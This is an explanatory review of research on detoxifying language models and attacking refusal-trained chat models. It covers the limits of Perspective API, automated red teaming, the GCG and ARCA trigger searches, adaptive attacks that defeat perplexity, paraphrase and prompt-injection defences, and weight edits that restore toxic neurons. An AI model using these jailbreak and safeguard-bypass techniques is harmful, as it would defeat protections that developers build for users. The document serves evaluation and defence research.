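A steering method applies the same strength to every signal its classifier has learned, including false ones. GeDi takes the estimated probability that the text is clean and raises it to the power ω. Suppose this probability is 0.55 after a neutral word, 0.50 after a harmless dialect word and 0.40 after an insult. The table shows how much GeDi would reduce the odds of the dialect word and the insult relative to the neutral word, before any filtering.

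| Strength ω | Insult's odds divided by | Dialect word's odds divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 24 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 14,000 | 17 |

A small error hardly matters at low strength, but at a strength of ω = 30 it makes an ordinary dialect word 17 times less likely relative to a neutral one.

In this example, if a hard prompt raises the insult's odds by a factor of 1,000, ω must rise by about 22 to cancel the effect. The same increase divides the dialect word's odds by a further 8. An operator who chooses one setting strong enough for the worst prompts therefore makes the dialect word less likely for all users, including those who never write a hostile prompt.

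A less biased classifier would allow stronger steering with the same penalty on the dialect word. If the estimate after that word were 0.525 instead of 0.50, the penalty at ω = 30 would be 4 instead of 17. Doubling ω to 60 would bring it back to about 16. Xu and colleagues measured the dialect gap at several strengths but did not test hard natural prompts or triggers, so the exact trade-off between robustness and dialect quality is unknown.

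Another method steers only when the text seems to be turning toxic. Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with five continuations each. Steering this way instead of at every token lowered perplexity from 47.1 to 37.6 but raised the toxicity probability from 4.0% to 14.3%. If the classifier that decides when to steer also misclassifies AAE as abuse, the method will steer AAE speakers' text more often than other people's.

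## Human raters against the automatic toxicity score in 2021

Nearly all the toxicity figures from 2020 and 2021 are Perspective API scores, so a method could lower the score more than it reduced how offensive people found the text. In September 2021 Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind compared the scores with human judgements in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. Their raters agreed that detoxification had reduced toxicity, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the texts that still scored high to be non-toxic.

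### Three methods and their combinations

The base model had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from C4, a web dataset whose makers had removed pages containing listed offensive words. Only 0.6% of C4's documents counted as toxic, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training data. Welbl and colleagues tested three methods:

- The training filter removes every document that Perspective API scores above a threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and a new model then learns from what is left. The strictest threshold kept 22% of the documents.
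- The test filter draws up to four continuations and returns the first that a separate classifier scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none does. This classifier learned from the Civil Comments data. The team chose it to avoid filtering and grading with the same tool.
- PPLM steers the model's internal state away from toxicity during generation.

The table gives toxicity probabilities with 25 continuations per prompt.

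| System | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training filter, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training filter, 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Test filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Test filter and PPLM | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Training filter (0.05) and test filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The best earlier results, from PPLM on GPT-2 in 2020, were 0.49 and 0.17. The combined methods cut these to a sixth and a seventeenth.

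The test filter contributed most on toxic prompts. Similar rejection sampling in the 2022 study of models with up to 530 billion parameters did far worse, leaving a toxicity probability of 78%. The two base models were almost equally toxic by this measure, but the one trained on C4 may have produced abuse less consistently after any given prompt. Four draws would then be more likely to include a harmless text.

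All the prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts. The DeepMind team did not test triggers or search for prompts that defeat the combined system.

### Human ratings of high-scoring texts

For each system, Welbl and colleagues showed raters 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens, a quarter of which followed toxic prompts. At least three people judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. Texts with high automatic scores were rare after detoxification, so the researchers oversampled them and weighted the ratings to compensate. Agreement between raters was only fair (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement). Raters disagreed about sarcasm, discriminatory political opinions and text that quotes an insult to reject it.

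On average, the systems with lower Perspective API scores also received lower human toxicity ratings, so the reductions were real. Among texts scoring above 0.75, however, the average human rating fell close to zero as detoxification became stronger, while the average automatic score stayed at about 0.85, according to DeepMind's summary of the study. One high-scoring text from a doubly filtered model described a spicy pale ale (0.90), and another advertised double bass lessons (0.95).

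Much of this happens because toxic texts become rarer after detoxification. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If 3% of a model's texts are toxic, about 17% of the flagged texts are false alarms. If detoxification lowers the toxic share to 0.1%, about 86% of the flagged texts are false alarms, even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed.

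The researchers also calculated the Spearman correlation between the automatic scores and the human ratings within each score band. A correlation of 1 means both put the texts in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The filtered model here is the one with the strictest training filter.

| Model and prompts | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, toxic prompts | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
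| Filtered model, toxic prompts | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Base model, non-toxic prompts | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Filtered model, non-toxic prompts | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.33 |

In the top band, the correlation between human ratings and the automatic score after toxic prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.13. After non-toxic prompts it was already slightly negative for the base model, so detoxification cannot have caused all of the disagreement. These correlations are also imprecise, because the team planned to sample about 45 top-band texts per model across both kinds of prompt, and found only three such texts for the system with all three methods. The fall in average human ratings is stronger evidence of false alarms.

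Some false alarms came from the test procedure. Stopping generation after 20 tokens can cut a word in half, and the fragment may look like a swear word. When Welbl and colleagues allowed up to 100 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences, the filtered model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.17 to 0.04, while the base model's fell only from 0.44 to 0.37. Because they changed the length limit and removed unfinished sentences at the same time, it is unclear how much of the drop came from cut-off words.

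Mentions of identity groups were another source of false alarms. Among the base model's texts that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its texts. Among the high-scoring texts from the model with the strictest training filter, the share was 30.2%. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. Detoxification had removed much of the openly abusive text, so the classifier's bias against group names accounted for more of the remaining high scores. One of the researchers read 50 of these high-scoring texts and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

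The comparison between dialects gave a similar result. The filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 after prompts in African-American English and 0.14 after prompts in White-Aligned English. Human raters gave its continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap in toxicity probability may therefore have come mostly from the classifier.

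### What the training filter cost

The raters noticed little loss of quality. The share of texts they found comprehensible, grammatical or consistent with the prompt always stayed within four percentage points of the base model's.

The model got worse at predicting human-written text after detoxification. Welbl and colleagues measured this using language-modelling loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, on C4 documents with low and high toxicity scores and on Wikipedia articles.

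| Training filter | C4, score below 0.1 | C4, score 0.5 or more | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |

The filter is meant to raise the model's loss on toxic documents, but the strictest filter also raised perplexity on Wikipedia from about 18 to 23. This left the model roughly as good at prediction as an unfiltered one with 417 million parameters. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use the wider context of a passage to predict its last word, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%.

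The filtered model's internal representations were also slightly less useful for detecting toxic text. PPLM's toxicity classifier had an F1 score of 0.73 when trained on them, down from 0.78. F1 combines the share of toxic texts found with the share of flags that are right. Removing toxic training text may thus weaken methods that rely on the model's internal representation of toxicity, as the 2025 experiments with text from 4chan also suggested.

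Loss rose more for some groups than for others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the base model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans initially had a lower loss than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but had the largest increase of any ethnic group tested. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on those in White-Aligned English.

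A small rise in loss would not have proved that a method is fair. Welbl and colleagues show that if a test filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, then for a text of n tokens

rise in loss per token ≤ −(ln ε) / n

Suppose a badly biased filter rejects 99.99% of texts about women, so that the system almost never writes about them. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 100, the loss on such a text still rises by at most 0.09, less than the increase the strictest training filter caused on Wikipedia.

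### Steering and grading with similar classifiers

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it can stop being a good measure," as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. A reward model is a classifier-like model that scores answers during training. The textbook describes *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance under a better one. This happens even with best-of-n sampling, where a program draws several texts and keeps the one with the highest score. The DeepMind test filter works in nearly the same way.

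A simplified model shows how the overlap inflates success. Let a classifier's score be s = t + e, where t is a text's real toxicity and e is the classifier's error. Choosing texts with low s favours texts with low t, but also those that the classifier underrates. If t and e are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then only half of any reduction in s is a reduction in t. The measured success depends on the grader:

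- If the grader makes the same errors, it records the whole reduction.
- If its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the steering classifier, it records 75%.
- If its errors are unrelated, it records 50%, which is the real improvement.

The detoxification studies differed in how directly they used Perspective API. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) rewarded each text with 1 minus its Perspective toxicity score. DAPT used Perspective only to choose training documents, and PPLM, GeDi and DExperts were connected to it less directly, through comments that Jigsaw had published. Tech Brew reported in *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used the service to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

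The DeepMind ratings offer a partial test of whether a classifier's scores become less informative when the same classifier is used for detoxification. Across all texts from the base model, the human ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with Perspective API and 0.59 with the test filter's classifier. After Perspective API had filtered the training data at a threshold of 0.05, its correlation fell to 0.30, while the other classifier's fell only to 0.54, as Goodhart's law predicts. The test filter gave the opposite result, with its own classifier's correlation holding at 0.62 and Perspective API's dropping to 0.35. Using the same classifier for detoxification and evaluation is therefore not the only reason that scores become less informative after detoxification.

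False alarms make models look less robust than they are, while overlap makes them look more robust. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless continuations, a model that never writes anything toxic still has a toxicity probability of about 12% with 25 continuations per prompt. The low rates that remain after detoxification may consist largely of such errors, so they are a poor basis for ranking methods. False alarms are much less likely to explain a rate of 45% on hard natural prompts, unless those prompts also cause many more of them.

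Overlap between the classifiers hides failures that both miss, such as politely worded prejudice. An attacker who wants to offend people could look for prompts that produce such text. An automated search that maximises the toxicity score would miss those prompts, and against a well-detoxified model it might mostly find prompts that produce false alarms. An adaptive attack therefore needs human judgement, or at least an independent classifier, to confirm its successes.

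### Toxic text that Perspective API misses

In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) studied missed toxicity directly by writing SASS, a set of 250 short English statements. Eight of its ten categories contain harmful remarks, such as blackmail, sexual harassment and stereotyping, mostly without swear words. The other two contain neutral sentences and harmless sentences that a classifier might flag, including friendly remarks with a swear word.

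The three researchers rated every statement and counted 181 (72.4%) as toxic. Perspective API flagged 34 statements, but only about 9 of those 181, a recall of 5%. Remarks in the sexual harassment category had an average human score of 80% and an automatic score of 22%. Perspective API scored all 18 harmless statements that contained swear words as toxic.

The 5% recall does not estimate how well Perspective API works on ordinary text, because the researchers kept 15 of the 25 statements in each harmful category only after checking that it scored them below 0.5. Recall therefore could not have been much above 40%. The researchers also assumed bad intentions when rating, so a remark about a woman being taller than her husband counted as misogyny. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate-speech test, Perspective API found 62% of the hateful ones.

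GPT-3, a more capable model, missed fewer of the toxic statements in SASS, finding 52% of them when given two labelled examples in its prompt. But it also flagged 28% of the neutral sentences and 79% of the harmless ones designed to cause false alarms.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. The limit hardly matters for 20-token continuations, but it could leave abuse near the end of a chat model's long answer unscored.

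### What later evaluations use

Welbl and colleagues considered automatic scores a useful, cheap first check and did not recommend abandoning classifiers or detoxification, but they doubted that lowering the scores further would make text less toxic to people. They called for harder test sets, separate tests for different kinds of toxicity, less biased classifiers and more human evaluation. DeepMind's summary recommends an "ensemble of metrics", so that a loss of dialect coverage, for example, is reported alongside an improvement in toxicity.

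In the DeepMind study, 62% of the human raters said at least once that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text. Later researchers have therefore often added more classifiers instead of using human raters. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) repeated its Perspective API evaluation with an open-weight classifier and got the same relative results. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) scored its models with four classifiers, one of which had served as the reward during training, and its main comparison held under all four. Agreement among classifiers is most convincing when they were trained on different data, but two of these four were trained on the same Jigsaw comments.

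Using a second classifier also reduces the risk that changes to the first will distort the results. Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version of Perspective API to rescore the outputs in HELM, a public comparison of 37 language models. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for its share of toxic text.

Other researchers ask a language model to rate toxicity. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, two such raters correlated with human scores at 0.77 and 0.72. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared language models with a trained toxicity classifier in nine languages, and Chinese was the only one in which the classifier matched human ratings better than every language model did. When a language model does the rating, the definition of toxicity depends on the wording of its instructions, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that developers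 track versions of these instructions no more carefully than they tracked versions of models. They recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them.

Developers of chat models now combine automatic and human checks. Google DeepMind's 2026 model card for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports automated safety scores, a manual review of flagged content and attacks by human testers. The reviewers found that the apparent failures were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious, much as the raters had found in 2021. The card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports unjustified refusals alongside automated safety results, because refusing harmless requests can raise a model's safety score.

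## From detoxified GPT-2 to jailbreaks of refusal-trained models

Most toxicity tests of 2020 and 2021 used fixed lists of prompts. A model can pass such a test and still fail on a prompt outside the list. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the list with a search. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. By mid-2023, researchers were running automated searches against chat models trained to refuse harmful requests.

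### One language model attacking another

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. Perez and colleagues red-teamed a chatbot that DeepMind had made from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, by putting a handwritten introduction before each conversation. Another copy of Gopher wrote the questions. They trained their own classifier to judge the replies because Perspective API doesn't take the earlier conversation into account and was inaccurate on this task.

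"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" first prompted Gopher to write questions for a chatbot. Of half a million different questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. The paper then trained the question writer with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase a reward, and rewarded it when the chatbot replied offensively. The rate rose above 40%, although the chatbot had not changed. Testing a random sample of the original questions would have missed most of this risk.

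The questions that achieved the higher rate were less varied. In the most effective version, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", so the attacker had mostly found one weakness. With a stronger penalty for departing from its original way of writing, the attacker produced questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries.

Unlike the triggers of 2019, these questions were ordinary English, and the search needed only the chatbot's replies, not its gradients. At most 19% of the questions generated by reinforcement learning were offensive, compared with 36% of those written by human adversaries, so a filter on offensive input would have let most of them through.

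A search that maximises a toxicity classifier's score also finds replies that the classifier wrongly rates as toxic. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports an automated search for toxic replies from Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta model trained to refuse harmful requests. Human participants could not get any reply that scored above 0.5. The search found one that scored 0.987, but it only explained that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient. Some of the search's advantage over people may therefore come from false positives.

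### The move to preference and refusal training

PPLM, GeDi and DExperts correct a model's choice of words during generation, but developers of chat models came to rely on training instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers adjust the first model's weights to make preferred answers more likely. RLHF can teach a model to decline requests, and it doesn't slow generation. It can also cover harms that a toxicity classifier would miss, such as politely worded instructions for a crime.

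For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew. Size made little difference for plain models, models given only a prompt asking for harmless answers, or models with rejection sampling. Rejection sampling may still have protected a model of a given size at least as well as RLHF did. The RLHF trend was more encouraging than the one in the 2022 study of detoxifying fine-tuning, where larger models kept more of their toxicity.

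### Why failed attacks did not prove robustness

Safety training also seemed to stop optimised triggers. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) kept toxic output as the target and attacked GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna with full access to their weights. LLaMA, a newer model from Meta, had no safety training. Vicuna was a version of LLaMA fine-tuned for conversation and to avoid toxic output.

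In each test, the model had to produce a chosen piece of toxic text, one to three tokens long, after a harmless conversation. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens before or after the user's question but could not change the marker that opens the chatbot's turn. Carlini and colleagues tried two search methods: ARCA, a stronger method related to the 2019 trigger search, and GBDA, which optimises a continuous approximation of the choice of tokens.

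| Model | ARCA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, before question | GBDA, after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

When the added tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. Safety training may explain the gap, but a low success rate can also reflect a weak search. ARCA almost never succeeded against LLaMA when the tokens came before the question, and GBDA succeeded at most 16% of the time against GPT-2, which has no defence.

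To measure how weak the search methods were, Carlini and colleagues constructed problems with known solutions. They ran GPT-2 on up to a million token sequences per problem and found some that made it produce an output that came up about once in a million tries. Each method then had to find any sequence with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

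A failed search of this quality is hardly evidence of safety. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that a working string exists, and that the search finds an existing string 11.1% of the time. After a failure, the chance that one exists is still

0.5 × 0.889 / (0.5 × 0.889 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

The 11.1% figure comes from harmless outputs on GPT-2, so it is only a rough guide to toxic outputs on Vicuna. But GPT-2 was easier to attack than Vicuna, and a search that misses most solutions on GPT-2 is unlikely to do better on Vicuna.

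Carlini and colleagues also attacked four systems that accept images as well as text. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so gradient methods work much better on images than on tokens. The attacks produced the chosen toxic text in every case. One of the systems, MiniGPT-4, contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so Vicuna was not robust to every input, even though it had resisted the text attacks. An image can produce internal vectors that no sequence of words would, so this does not prove that a working text attack exists, but Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find one.

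Their paper warns against treating the failed text attacks as proof of robustness. Three months later, the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) nevertheless cited the paper as showing that aligned models "can effectively counter a wide range of (white-box) NLP attacks".

### The 2019 trigger search aimed at chat models

A better search appeared the next month. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, adapted the trigger search of 2019 to chat models. Carlini and Nasr were on this team too. The method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string s after a harmful request r and looks for the s that minimises

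L(s) = −ln P(y | r, s)

where y is the opening of an answer that agrees to help. The 2019 search had raised the probability of about thirty complete hateful statements. An opening is enough for GCG because chat models tend to continue as they began, which Carlini and colleagues had also observed with toxic openings.

GCG chooses replacement tokens much as the 2019 search did, but it compares replacements across all positions at every step instead of improving one position at a time. It can also optimise a single string for many requests and several models at once. GCG takes far more computation, testing about 256,000 candidate strings in a standard run, compared with about 600 in one sweep of the 2019 search.

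Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that changes one preselected position per step, and let both test the same number of candidates. The table shows how often each search made a model write an exact harmful text, and how often a single string worked on 100 new harmful requests.

| Model | Exact text, AutoPrompt | Exact text, GCG | New requests, AutoPrompt | New requests, GCG |
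|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 3% | 57% | 35% | 84% |

The exact texts included profanity and threats as well as dangerous advice, so toxic output was still among the targets. Vicuna's 88% is not directly comparable with the 8% in the earlier study, because the attacker now controlled the entire user message and no harmless conversation came before it. The comparison with AutoPrompt is cleaner because the model was the same. On Llama 2, a better search raised success on new requests from AutoPrompt's 35% to 84%, so the lower figure reflected the limits of AutoPrompt's search.

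The strings also worked on some commercial models whose weights the attackers could not see. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of four strings worked. By that measure, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4, 66.0% to Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% to Anthropic's Claude 2. Without the strings, none of these models, all now long out of date, complied with more than 8% of the requests. One researcher then spent up to 30 seconds rewording the human-readable part of each prompt that had failed on GPT-3.5, and succeeded with nearly all of them.

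### Transfer between models and the type of safety training

Transfer was much less reliable in later tests. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy optimised GCG strings on the same combinations of models as Zou and colleagues and tried them on 13 open models. Six of these had learned from comparisons between answers (preference optimisation), through either RLHF or the simpler direct preference optimisation (DPO). The strings barely increased the rate of harmful answers from any of these six, but they worked on some of the other seven, which had learned only from example answers. Two other attack methods also transferred poorly.

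Poor transfer protects a model only against static attacks. Someone with the weights can optimise a string on the model itself, as Meade and colleagues also did. Averaged over three strings, the rate of harmful answers rose by 29 to 51 percentage points for five of the six preference-trained models and by 4 points for the sixth, Llama-2-13B-chat. Only Llama-2-13B-chat fits their description of such models as "extremely hard to jailbreak". Even its average implies that one string worked on 3 of the 25 requests and the other two on none, and an attacker would keep the one that worked.

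For Llama-2-7B-chat, the average was 29 points, far below the 84% that Zou and colleagues had reported. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Meade and colleagues used a classifier to recognise harmful answers, whereas Zou and colleagues looked for stock refusal phrases, a method that can count a useless answer as a success.

Refusing plain requests turned out to be a poor sign of robustness. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model without safety training on answers written by Llama-2-7B-chat. Averaged over five benchmarks, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, and Llama-2-7B-chat gave none. But adversarial strings optimised for 100 steps with GCG raised the fine-tuned model's rate by at least 40 percentage points, while Llama-2-7B-chat's rate did not change. Strings optimised on the fine-tuned model also worked on new kinds of request, including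 hate speech.

It is less clear that preference optimisation causes the difference. In the study's one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a small model on the same data, one with DPO and one on example answers, and the two were about equally easy to attack. They suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly. Developers had also put several of the more robust models through extensive human red teaming, so better data could explain the gap just as well as the training method.

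### Early defences and adaptive attacks

GCG strings look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to block prompts with high perplexity. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested such a filter along with several other defences. The filter caught almost every GCG string but also blocked some ordinary prompts.

They then attacked the filter adaptively by adding perplexity to the search objective. The new strings usually passed a filter that scored the whole prompt, but only about 20% passed one that checked ten tokens at a time. Putting more weight on perplexity stopped the strings from working as jailbreaks.

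Another defence used ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt before it went to the chat model. The attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack string. But an attacker with access to the paraphrasing model could bypass this defence. Using Llama 2 as the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues found a prompt that made it return ten attack tokens unchanged. Training on human-written attacks did not help against GCG, which still succeeded about 95% of the time.

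Jain and colleagues left open whether better text optimisers would eventually defeat the filters. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, mostly without relying on such optimisers. They used reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes variations of a prompt, and human attackers. Their published examples are fluent English, which a perplexity filter is unlikely to block. They still consider gradient methods for text unreliable.

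Of the twelve defences, only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly aim to prevent harmful answers. RPO adds an optimised safety text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains the model against known attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The other ten mainly defend against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. Against one of these, MetaSecAlign, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

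In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. The researchers mostly tested defences one at a time and set no tight limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. The rates therefore do not measure how hard it would be to attack a commercial product.

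Jailbreaks still appear less effective in fixed tests. In the MLCommons benchmark of 2026, known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by less than eight percentage points. Nobody had optimised those jailbreaks against the tested models, so an adaptive attacker might raise the share by more.

### How similar are detoxification and refusal training?

GCG builds directly on the 2019 triggers. It uses the same gradient shortcut, with a different target and a more thorough search. Researchers have also repeated the old mistake of relying on fixed test prompts. Many defences for chat models passed such tests and then failed against attackers who adapted to the defences.

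DAPT and refusal training are also similar in that both work best on inputs that resemble their training data. DAPT taught GPT-2 to continue ordinary clean documents, and refusal training often teaches a chat model to decline plainly worded requests. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that the progress is mostly in average cases and that worst-case security has barely improved. The same distinction between average and worst cases applies to DExperts' results on neutral and hard prompts.

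Using similar classifiers for defence and evaluation has also become a problem again. Researchers now often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence whose output filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly without stopping prompts whose harmful answers the judge misses. Using Perspective API created the same risk in the detoxification studies.

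Steering methods such as GeDi reweight every token, making hostile text less likely throughout an answer, whereas refusal is closer to a single decision at the start. Suppose an attacker wants a particular 20-token answer. If steering keeps the probability of each token at 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 1%. If training lowers the probability of only the first three tokens to 0.8 and leaves the rest at 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about 43%. This would explain why GCG can concentrate on the opening words, although the difference is less clear-cut in real models.

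Refusal training changes the weights, as DAPT did with GPT-2, while most of the detoxification methods changed only decoding. Someone who has the model's files can switch off a steering method immediately, but has to modify the network to remove refusals, for example by fine-tuning or pruning it. For a trigger search, a refusal-trained model is as simple to attack as a DAPT model.

The criterion for a successful attack has also changed. One insult can make a whole text toxic, but harmful instructions are useful only if they work. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work. Counting every answer without a refusal as a success therefore overstates the danger. However, one correct answer may be all an attacker needs, whereas a single insult does little damage when shown to the person who provoked it.

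Some researchers argue that refusal should be easier than detoxification. An insult can be acceptable in some contexts, such as a quotation in a novel, but a model could refuse to give instructions for explosives in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. A model would have to recognise the purpose behind the questions, which is at least as hard as recognising a quotation.

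Because of these differences, the GPT-2 results are a poor basis for predicting how often a current chat model will fail. They are better evidence of how evaluations go wrong, because both kinds of defence have shown a gap between static and adaptive tests. No published study appears to have run a search like GCG on both GeDi or DExperts and a refusal-trained version of the same base model, so it is unknown which approach would better resist an adaptive attacker.

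## Whether training removes toxic behaviour or only suppresses it

Further training on clean text lowered GPT-2's toxicity in 2020 but did not eliminate it, which led Gehman and colleagues to ask whether a language model can ever fully "forget" the toxic text it has learned from. They suspected that GPT-2 had memorised some of it, or that toxic examples are unusually hard to unlearn. An attacker may be able to restore abusive output with the right input if training has only made the model less likely to write abuse, but not if training has removed the ability.

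To find out whether training removes toxic behaviour or only suppresses it, researchers have inspected models' internal vectors, edited their weights and retrained them. If editing or retraining restores toxic output, the model probably still had the ability to produce it. A prompt might not have restored it, though, because someone who can change the weights has far more control over the model than someone who can only type a message.

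### Toxic neurons before and after training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 Medium before and after training it against toxicity. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 neurons, and every neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. If x is the model's internal vector for the text so far, the neurons in a layer together add

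Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

to x. The activation function σ is near zero for most negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The key determines when a neuron responds, and the value determines which words it then makes more likely.

To find the neurons that promote abuse, Lee and colleagues first trained a linear classifier on GPT-2's final-layer vectors for Jigsaw comments. The classifier was 94% accurate, and its weights give a direction in GPT-2's internal space that corresponds to toxicity. They then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to that direction. Several of these neurons promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting just one of their value vectors from the final layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 hard natural prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

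For the training, Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Plain GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation, y⁺, and PPLM, steered towards toxicity, wrote the other, y⁻. DPO minimises

−ln s( β ln[P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)] − β ln[P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)] )

where s is the logistic function, P is the probability under the model in training and P₀ the probability under the original. The loss starts at ln 2 and falls as the clean continuation gains probability relative to the toxic one. DPO lowered the average toxicity score to 0.208 and raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.3.

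DPO barely changed the toxic value vectors. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic neurons responded less strongly because tiny adjustments across many earlier neurons consistently shifted x away from the toxic neurons' keys. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

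To test whether DPO had removed toxic behaviour or only suppressed it, researchers multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons, out of about 98,000 neurons, by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and perplexity stayed at 23.3. For example, if DPO reduced x · k from 2 to 0.2, the neuron's activation would drop from 1.95 to 0.12, and multiplying the key by ten would bring x · k back to 2.

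Lee and colleagues did not run a control with the same edit to the original GPT-2, where amplifying seven toxic neurons would probably also have increased toxicity. The score may therefore have returned almost exactly to its old level partly because they happened to amplify the neurons by a factor of ten. The edit does show that the toxic neurons still work after DPO, but it requires access to the weights, and anyone with that access could have downloaded the original GPT-2 instead. Lee and colleagues did not look for a prompt that has the same effect.

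The toxic neurons also explain only a small part of what DPO does. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, 2024) took four models without DPO and set only their toxic neurons to the activations those neurons have after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, but only 16.5% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved the model away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity.

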